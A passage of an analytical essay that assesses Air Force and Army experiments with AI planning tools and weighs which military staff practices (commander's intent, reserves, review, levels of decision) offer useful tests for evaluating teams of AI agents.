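The release gives no sample sizes, but the percentages set a lower limit on them. If each plan either passed or failed, a result that rounds to 97% needs at least 29 plans, and one that rounds to 48% needs at least 21. Even with samples that small, a gap between 28 out of 29 and 10 out of 21 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The more serious doubts are about what the Air Force compared.

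The comparison was between the best of several tools and the typical performance of people. The release doesn't give the average tool's score or the best human team's, so a commander who had to pick a tool without trying them all would not know how well it was likely to perform. A fairer comparison would match the best tool with the best human team, and the average tool with the average team.

Colonel John Ohlund, who led the programme, described further differences in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. People and software both received about 20 pages of background documents, including spreadsheets of missiles and jammers. The company behind the 97% had converted all of it into a form its software could use. The people had to remember the material while solving unfamiliar problems for an hour, under deliberate pressure.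 Most had trained for air operations only. One had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

Part of the gap may therefore come from memory and preparation. Ohlund said that people forgot or misremembered the documents, whereas "the computer does not forget". A well-organised table of the same data might have raised people's score well above 48%. The software's time of under one minute also excludes the company's preparation. This matters less if a unit can prepare the data once and use it for hundreds of problems, and people in a real emergency are also under pressure. DASH-3 is a reasonable test of whether software or people would help more in a crisis, but it is weaker evidence that software plans better than people who know their job and have their usual equipment.

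The scoring rule could also make a large difference, and Henley doesn't explain it. Suppose a plan had to pass five independent tests to count as valid. People who passed each test slightly more than 86% of the time would pass all five only 48% of the time, and the best tool would need to pass each test about 99.4% of the time to reach 97%. A rule this strict makes sense if any single fault ruins a plan, but a score for each test would show what people got wrong. It would also help to know who judged the plans and whether they knew which came from software.

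DASH-3 did little to test whether the tools had overcome the weakness Claude described, because the simulation could not fully include weather. The organisers announced weather effects such as airfield closures manually, so a tool that ignored clouds might have lost few points.

The result also covers only a small part of planning. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's process for producing a plan that a force can carry out, according to Breaking Defense. Ohlund considered none of the companies' six tools ready for operational use. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the software's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

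### What kind of software was it?

The Air Force did not name the companies or describe how their tools worked. Ohlund said that language models carry a particular risk of hallucinations (false or irrelevant output), and that his team saw none in DASH-3. Some of the tools may therefore have contained a language model, but the published accounts do not show that the best one did, or that any was an agent that worked through a problem by calling tools.

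The task in DASH-2 didn't need a language model. Matching weapons to targets under limits of range, time and stock is an old problem in mathematical optimisation, and a conventional program can generate thousands of answers in an hour. Choosing the infrared weapon in cloudy weather looks like the kind of mistake such a program makes when its developers leave out a constraint, although a language model could make it too. The 97% isn't evidence about language-model agents, but people who evaluate those agents can learn from how the Air Force ran the experiments.

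### Language models on a planning staff

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. Both used Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran the language model GPT-4o.

In the first, officers on an army staff course played a wargame set in the Pacific. The organisers at first discouraged the team from using Donovan. Once the organisers allowed it, the team immediately asked for a plan. The plan looked sound but did not account for resource limits. Thirty minutes into the game, the players realised that it would not work. Even then, one of them defended it by saying, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team nearly lost the game because of the delay in changing the plan.

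The plan failed the feasibility test, and the officers on the course didn't notice in time. Wilcox and Metcalf attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first proposal one sees. That is plausible, but they report no result for a team without the software, and people also defend their colleagues' bad plans. To test whether it matters who teams think wrote the plan, an evaluator could give many teams the same flawed plan, tell half of them that a person wrote it, and measure how long each team takes to find the flaw. A third group could list the resource limits before seeing any plan.

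In the second exercise, students on a course for army strategists had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the model's first recommendation. The lead instructor noticed that the students never considered Taiwan. The model's output, the scenario and the students' papers didn't mention it either.

One exercise can't support Wilcox and Metcalf's general conclusion that such models can't reason about situations without precedent. Taiwan comes up often in discussions of China, so the model probably had plenty of relevant training data and didn't apply it. It's unclear from the account whether anyone asked the model what the proposal had left out, which would have been a simple check. The students had missed the same point.

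Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the exercises are also a poor guide to what current models can do. With newer models, people could still accept a plausible plan without checking its resources, and this risk may grow as plans become more convincing.

### Which tests suit civilian agents?

An evaluator could adopt three of the five tests unchanged, namely feasibility, completeness and adequacy. Feasibility applies to any agent with a budget and a list of tools. Plan validators already test a strict form of it in tasks with exact rules. Completeness and adequacy apply to any plan with a stated aim, although the evaluator may first have to find out what the user wants. Measures of performance and effectiveness also need no changes.

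Judging acceptability requires a value from outside the plan, such as what a correct answer is worth to the user. Checking distinguishability is useful when an agent offers several options or tries several plans and keeps the best. If four plans for finding new customers all begin with the same outdated mailing list, all four will fail.

To check whether a judge, human or model, can apply the tests, the evaluator can take a sound plan and make copies that each fail one test. For the library, one copy might give the van only Saturday, another might leave the books in their crates, and a third might include a second option that differs from the first only in the name of the hire firm. The judge should pass the original and reject each copy for the right reason. A judge that approves the Saturday copy has made the same mistake as the officers in the Pacific wargame.

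## Where does the comparison with armies and supply hold, and where does it fail?

An evaluator can borrow a few military tests for judging a single plan without accepting much else about the comparison. Some officers go further and claim that armies worked out long ago how to organise many agents, and that AI developers should copy them. If they are right, an evaluator could judge a team of agents partly by how closely it resembles a good headquarters.

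### The case for copying armies

Marshall (2026), a retired US Army lieutenant colonel who now builds agent workflows, puts this claim most strongly in *The Digital Battle Staff*: "the military solved the multi-agent coordination problem before electricity existed". His history begins in 1795, when Louis-Alexandre Berthier divided the headquarters of the French Army of Italy into four departments: movements, secretariat, accounting and intelligence. Napoleon took command the next year. As armies grew to hundreds of thousands of men, a general could no longer ride to every unit. The staff gathered information for him and turned his decisions into written orders, so separate corps could march and find food at the same time.

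According to Marshall, AI companies have arrived at the same design without consulting military doctrine. He lists systems from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google in which a lead agent divides work among others, and compares this to the separate evolution of wings in birds and bats. He says his own agents also fail as platoons do when nobody explains the purpose of a task or checks the work.

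The resemblance is weaker evidence than Marshall suggests. Engineers work in companies with managers and departments, so they did not have to discover hierarchy on their own. A design's popularity among companies doesn't show that it performs best. In one passage, Marshall also gives "decentralized" teams the error amplification that Kim and colleagues reported for independent agents. That figure is more than twice the one for teams of equals.

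*Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) focuses less on the structure of the staff than on how a commander gives orders. Nichols, a cyber officer in the US Air Force, wants the Pentagon to treat agents as subordinates instead of tools. A human commander would tell them the purpose and limits of a mission, qualify them on particular tasks, and expect them to keep working when cut off. He proposes a one-year trial with about six units, each with ten people and the rest agents. His own evidence comes from a hobby project in which dozens of agents in his basement look for underpriced AI hardware, and he acknowledges that only he audits them.

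### Officers who want a different staff

In *Rethink Napoleonic Staff*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025) argue that the inherited staff structure has to change. Marshall cites them and agrees that human staffs are now too slow. But Jensen and Strohmeyer also object to the staff's size and its tendency to centralise decisions, which are faults of the design itself.

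They propose three replacements. In a Networked Staff, each section keeps a few people who work through their own AI agent. In a Relational Staff, competing groups of agents write whole plans and the commander chooses between them. An Adaptive Staff is organised around planning, execution and assessment, and the results of each feed into the others.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude compared the three designs in scenarios based on Chinese military doctrine, and all preferred the Adaptive Staff. The researchers then discussed the models' answers in three workshops with about ten officers each. None of the three kinds of staff actually planned an operation, and Jensen and Strohmeyer call the results "only illustrative". The CSIS summary, *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, nevertheless describes the Adaptive model as "proving most effective and resilient", and Marshall repeats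 this. The Pentagon's AI office funded the work, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, whose software the team used.

Their view that staffs can fail at coordination has better support. In Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures* (2025), Jensen writes that headquarters have grown to handle more information, which has led to diminishing returns and "a coordination nightmare". *Sherman on Staffs* quotes an 1874 French report that attributes France's defeat by Prussia in 1870 to two organisations working in parallel. Generals directed the troops and left the troops' material needs to a separate supply service, which often worked "at random" and exhausted itself.

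The Prussians had a better staff, so the same war also shows how valuable a good one can be. But if one army with a specialised staff can coordinate well and another badly, an evaluator learns little from how closely a system of agents resembles a headquarters, and has to test each practice separately.

### Stating the purpose as well as the task

In mission command, commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why (the commander's intent) and let them work out how. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 1-1, Mission Command* (2023) traces the practice to the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke, who saw that war had become too unpredictable for detailed orders from the centre. Armies define intent differently. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) quotes an Australian definition that includes the method as well as the purpose and end state.

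Marshall gives the example of an agent merging duplicate tags in a collection of notes. If it knows only the task, it may merge tags that mean different things. If it knows the tags exist to help people find notes quickly, it may ask before merging a doubtful pair. Army officers learn the intent of commanders two levels above them, and Marshall wants agents to have the same information.

Marshall supports this with a wargame at the US Army Command and General Staff College in November 2025, in which a model judged the outcomes of moves. Short prompts that stated the intent produced "far more realistic adjudications" than detailed ones. But the model had the scenario, the relevant doctrine and probability tables in its memory, so it had plenty of detail with either kind of prompt. Marshall reports no scores or number of trials. In the SWE-agent experiments, by contrast, all four models fixed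 more bugs when the scaffold kept repeating a standard plan, which is guidance about how to work.

An evaluator can test the value of a stated purpose directly. Suppose an agent receives 100 pairs of tags that are true duplicates and 100 that only look alike, such as "Turkey" for the country and "turkey" for the food. These are invented results:

| Instructions | True duplicates merged | Different tags wrongly merged |
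|---|---|---|
| Task only | 97 | 61 |
| Task and purpose | 95 | 22 |
| Task and irrelevant text of the same length | 96 | 58 |

Stating the purpose prevented 39 wrong merges but also prevented two correct ones. The irrelevant text made almost no difference, so the length of the instructions doesn't explain the improvement.

To score such a test, the evaluator needs a precise statement of the intent. *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language* (2022) represents intent as a set of goals and constraints. For the tags, the goal might be that users find a note within two searches, and a constraint might be that no tag with a distinct meaning disappears. *How do you Command an Army of Intelligent Things?* (2017) predicted that machines would need intent stated this formally and that people would find it "infuriating" to do so. Language models accept vague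 instructions, but they may fill the gaps with assumptions that nobody checks.

Nichols's condition that subordinates should act on intent when cut off is also a good basis for a test. The evaluator stops the orchestrator's messages halfway through a run and changes the situation so that the original order no longer serves its purpose. Some runs should require the subagent to adapt. Others should require it to wait, for example because the next step would delete a customer's data, so that the test doesn't reward recklessness.

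### How much should a subordinate decide?

Officers disagree about mission command. Hill and Niemi (2017), in *The Trouble with Mission Command*, argue that mission command is one way of commanding among many, and that the US Army wrongly treats it as a complete philosophy. In their view, history shows that both central and dispersed control can work, depending on technology and circumstances. A Macedonian phalanx, for example, worked only if its soldiers moved as one, so independent decisions would have been disastrous. Hill and Niemi also expect decisions to move up the chain of command in automated units, because no junior officer could usefully intervene at machine speed.

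Defenders of delegation can also cite examples, such as a failed mission near Bihac in Bosnia, where French troops came under artillery fire in March 1994. According to the U.S. Air Force, NATO aircraft arrived within minutes, but the UN's representative took hours to authorise an attack. By then the crews could not find the targets again, and the mission ended without a strike. The Air Force also concedes that it has praised decentralisation for decades while centralising much of its own structure.

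Hill and Niemi propose deciding where control should lie by asking how the decision cycle works, how complex the problem is, how much time and effort communication takes, and what failure would mean. These questions suit agents well. Choosing which article to read next is quick and harmless, so a subagent can decide alone. A decision to refund $50,000 should go to the orchestrator or a person. In less obvious cases, the evaluator can change only which level makes the decision, then compare success, cost and harm.

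Hill and Niemi argue for central control partly on the grounds that good judgement is rare, so an army should let its best minds make more of the decisions. This argument applies to a team of agents when the orchestrator runs a stronger model than its subagents. If they all run the same model, they have the same underlying ability and differ mainly in what they have read, so the decision should usually go to the agent with the most relevant information.

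### A staff that checks the work

Marshall cites a finding that 68% of failures in agent teams came from poor instructions before execution or poor checks after it. A single agent can fail in the same ways, so the finding supports clear instructions and checking more than it supports having a staff.

A check is less useful when the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the worker. Suppose that 10% of a worker's results are wrong and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors, leaving 2% of results wrong. If the reviewer shares the misunderstanding behind half of the errors, it misses all of those and still catches 80% of the rest, leaving 6% of results wrong. Human staff also make some of the same mistakes as each other, but two copies of one model are likely to share more of them than two officers with different careers.

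An evaluator can measure this by giving the reviewer a mix of correct work and real errors made by the worker's model, then repeating the test with a reviewer that runs a different model. Artificial errors such as misspelled names would be too easy to catch. The correct work shows how often the reviewer raises false alarms, which also use up time and tokens.

### Keeping something in reserve

Commanders often hold some troops back to respond to trouble or exploit a success. A scaffold can start new agents at any time, so the useful reserve is unused budget rather than idle agents.

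Take three subagents with a total of 90,000 tokens. Each needs 20,000, but has a one-in-four chance of running into trouble and needing 40,000. If each receives a fixed share of 30,000, the team succeeds only when none of them has trouble, with a probability of 0.75³, or 42%. If each receives 20,000 and the orchestrator keeps 30,000, the team can also survive one case of trouble:

0.75³ + 3 × 0.25 × 0.75² = 84%

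With the reserve, the team therefore succeeds twice as often on the same budget. But this assumes the subagents get into trouble independently. If one cause affects all three at once, such as a website that none of them can read, the chance of success is 75% with or without the reserve. An evaluator can test a real team by keeping its total budget fixed and varying the share that the orchestrator holds back.

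### Friction, and plans that fail on contact

The Prussian officer Carl von Clausewitz used the word friction for the many small difficulties that separate real war from war on paper. A messenger gets lost, rain slows the guns, or a tired unit starts late. These difficulties add up. If ten units must arrive together and each has a 95% chance of being on time, there is only a 60% chance that all ten will be on time.

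Agents also face friction, such as timeouts, changed web pages and badly formatted tool calls. Calling these problems friction doesn't help an evaluator predict which will happen or how often, so the evaluator still has to measure them.

Military writers draw different lessons from the failure of plans. Marshall wants more thought at the start, and says that commanders spend up to 40% of their planning time on understanding the mission. Liikola and Blomvall (2025), in *Beyond Linear Planning*, argue that step-by-step planning is inadequate because the opponent keeps adapting, and want plans that change continuously. An evaluator can compare the two approaches in agents by keeping the total budget fixed and varying how many tokens the agent uses before its first action. Half of the tasks should go as expected, and in the other half an assumption behind the plan should turn out to be false.

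Jensen and Strohmeyer mention an old saying that plans are worthless but planning is priceless. Officers who argue over a plan learn why the alternatives were rejected, and they miss this if software writes the plan for them. A subagent that receives only a finished plan also lacks those reasons. To find out how much this matters, the evaluator can give some subagents the plan alone and others the plan with its assumptions and rejected options, then make one of the assumptions false.

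### Does hierarchy help in general?

The experiments by Kim and colleagues support hierarchy mainly for work that divides into parallel parts, such as financial research, and even there agents could achieve most of the gain without coordinating. In web research, a team of equals beat a single agent by 9.2%. On the step-by-step tasks of PlanCraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent.

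These experiments don't fully test Marshall's claim. A military staff prepares decisions for a commander, whereas an orchestrator makes them. The standard teams also had only three agents besides the orchestrator, while Berthier developed his system for armies too large for one person to direct. Hierarchy may become more useful as teams grow, because the number of possible conversations between agents rises quickly. Those conversations consume resources, much as armies consumed supplies.

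### The animal that eats its load

*Supplying War*, by the historian Martin van Creveld, is a study of military logistics first published in 1977. Its closing chapter, *Logistics in perspective* (van Creveld, 2023), describes supply as a series of difficulties that return in another form after armies solve them. According to *Some Thoughts on van Creveld's “Supplying War”*, armies before the late 19th century could easily carry their ammunition and mainly needed food and fodder. Van Creveld's central theme is that these armies mostly lived off the land they marched through. His critic John Lynn thought that the phrase "living off the land" covered too many different practices.

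Carrying food instead has a built-in limit because, as *Collections* (2022) explains, the people and animals that move supplies have to eat too. Take a pack animal that carries 100 kg and eats 5 kg a day. After 20 days it has eaten its whole load. If it must also carry fodder for the return journey, a trip of d days each way delivers

100 − 10d kg

| Days each way | Delivered per animal | Animals needed to deliver 1,000 kg |
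|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 kg | 13 |
| 5 | 50 kg | 20 |
| 8 | 20 kg | 50 |
| 9 | 10 kg | 100 |
| 10 | 0 kg | no number is enough |

Extra animals deliver more at short distances but can't extend the range beyond ten days. Only grazing, local food or depots along the way can do that.

Messages between agents also use up the budget they are meant to help manage. Suppose a team has 100,000 tokens and exchanges four rounds of messages, with each message taking 500 tokens to write and read. If n agents all write to one another, they exchange n(n − 1) messages per round, compared with 2n if each agent only receives a message from an orchestrator and replies.

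| Agents | Left for the task, all write to one another | Left for the task, through an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96,000 | 92,000 |
| 4 | 76,000 | 84,000 |
| 7 | 16,000 | 72,000 |
| 8 | over budget by 12,000 | 68,000 |

This is the best argument for a hierarchy in large teams. But a hierarchy loses detail, because each agent has to compress what it knows into short messages, and the orchestrator compresses them again before passing them on.

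Agents use more tokens on messages as they communicate more, regardless of distance. Unlike a pack animal, which eats every day, an idle agent uses no tokens, so a team can save its budget by communicating less. The length of a run does matter, because a model usually rereads its history at every call. If a 500-token message stays in the history for 20 more calls, the model reads an additional 10,000 tokens, though providers often charge less for repeated text. An evaluator can measure all this by counting the tokens used on messages.

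Unlike an army's supplies, the computation that most civilian agents use doesn't have to be carried to where it is needed, and an enemy can't capture it on the way. Military agents are a partial exception. Nichols warns that an opponent can cut the connection to a distant data centre, and that a contract dispute can end access to a model before any fighting starts. He therefore runs smaller models on his own machines. But an enemy can capture a model that travels with a unit, so he advises sending only one that its owner can accept losing.

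### Where agents differ from soldiers

An evaluator can copy an agent, restore it to an earlier state and run it 50 times, whereas an army can't fight the same battle again to find out whether another plan would have worked. Evaluators therefore have less need for many of the methods that militaries use in place of experiments, such as arguing from a few famous battles. This advantage doesn't extend to actions in the real world, because restarting an agent won't restore a deleted file or reverse an unwise payment.

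Copying also spreads faults. Nichols observes that a flaw in a model may affect every agent that runs it, whereas one soldier's bad day doesn't affect a thousand others. If ten different agents each have a 2% chance of missing a warning, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all ten miss it is practically zero, but it could be close to 2% if they are copies with the same blind spot. A larger team of copies is therefore a much weaker safeguard than you might expect from its size, although the developer can repair every copy at once.

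Agents also can't be held accountable for what they do. A soldier who disobeys may lose a career or face trial, but an agent has no career and can't be legally guilty. Nichols concludes that all responsibility falls on the human commander, which is hard to reconcile with his wish to let agents act freely. The U.S. Air Force warns that commanders who are held accountable for things beyond their control protect themselves by keeping decisions at the top. An owner who is responsible for everything an agent does likewise has good reason to restrict it.

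Most tasks given to AI agents have no enemy. Liikola and Blomvall describe war as a "reciprocal hostile activity", in which the opponent studies a plan to defeat it. A software bug doesn't adapt to the agent repairing it. Some civilian work, such as cybersecurity or bargaining with dishonest suppliers, does involve opponents, and tests for that work should include an opponent that reacts. In other work, military advice to act fast and conceal one's intentions could do harm, because users need to see what an agent plans to do and have time to stop it.

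Officers build trust by training together. In the Boer War of 1899–1902, most British headquarters had improvised staffs that had little chance to train together and didn't know their commanders. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Primus inter pares vel primos* attributes poor command and high losses to this. Copies of a model have identical training, but they share no experience of working together unless the scaffold stores it, and a model update can make that experience a poor guide.

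Nichols relies instead on a record of results for each kind of task. He reports that Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. An officer who can plan a campaign can presumably also read a map, but an agent that succeeds at a hard task may still fail at an easy one. Evaluators should therefore test easy tasks too, and retest them after every update.

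### Which comparisons are useful?

| Comparison | Value | Test or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose as well as task | Usable test | Add the purpose, or irrelevant text of the same length, and use cases in which literal obedience does harm |
| Acting when cut off | Usable test | Stop the orchestrator's messages and change the situation |
| Level of decision | Usable test | Move one decision between subagent and orchestrator |
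| A staff that checks work | Usable test | Give reviewers the worker model's real errors, mixed with correct work |
| Reserves | Usable test | Keep the total budget fixed and vary the share held back |
| Plans that fail on contact | Usable test | Make an assumption false and compare early planning with continuous revision |
| Friction | Only illustrates | Names small difficulties that add up, but doesn't predict them |
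| The pack animal | Only illustrates | Shows how transport can consume its load, but messages follow a different formula |
| Staff sections as agent roles | Only illustrates | Suggests a division of work, which still has to beat a single agent |
| "Armies solved coordination" | Misleads | Staffs have failed, and officers still dispute how to command |
| Long supply lines | Misleads for most civilian agents | Distance doesn't determine the cost of computation |
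| Strength in numbers | Misleads | Copies of one model can fail together |
| Rank and answerability | Misleads | Responsibility stays with people |
| Trust from shared training | Misleads | Identical training isn't shared experience, and an update can change behaviour |
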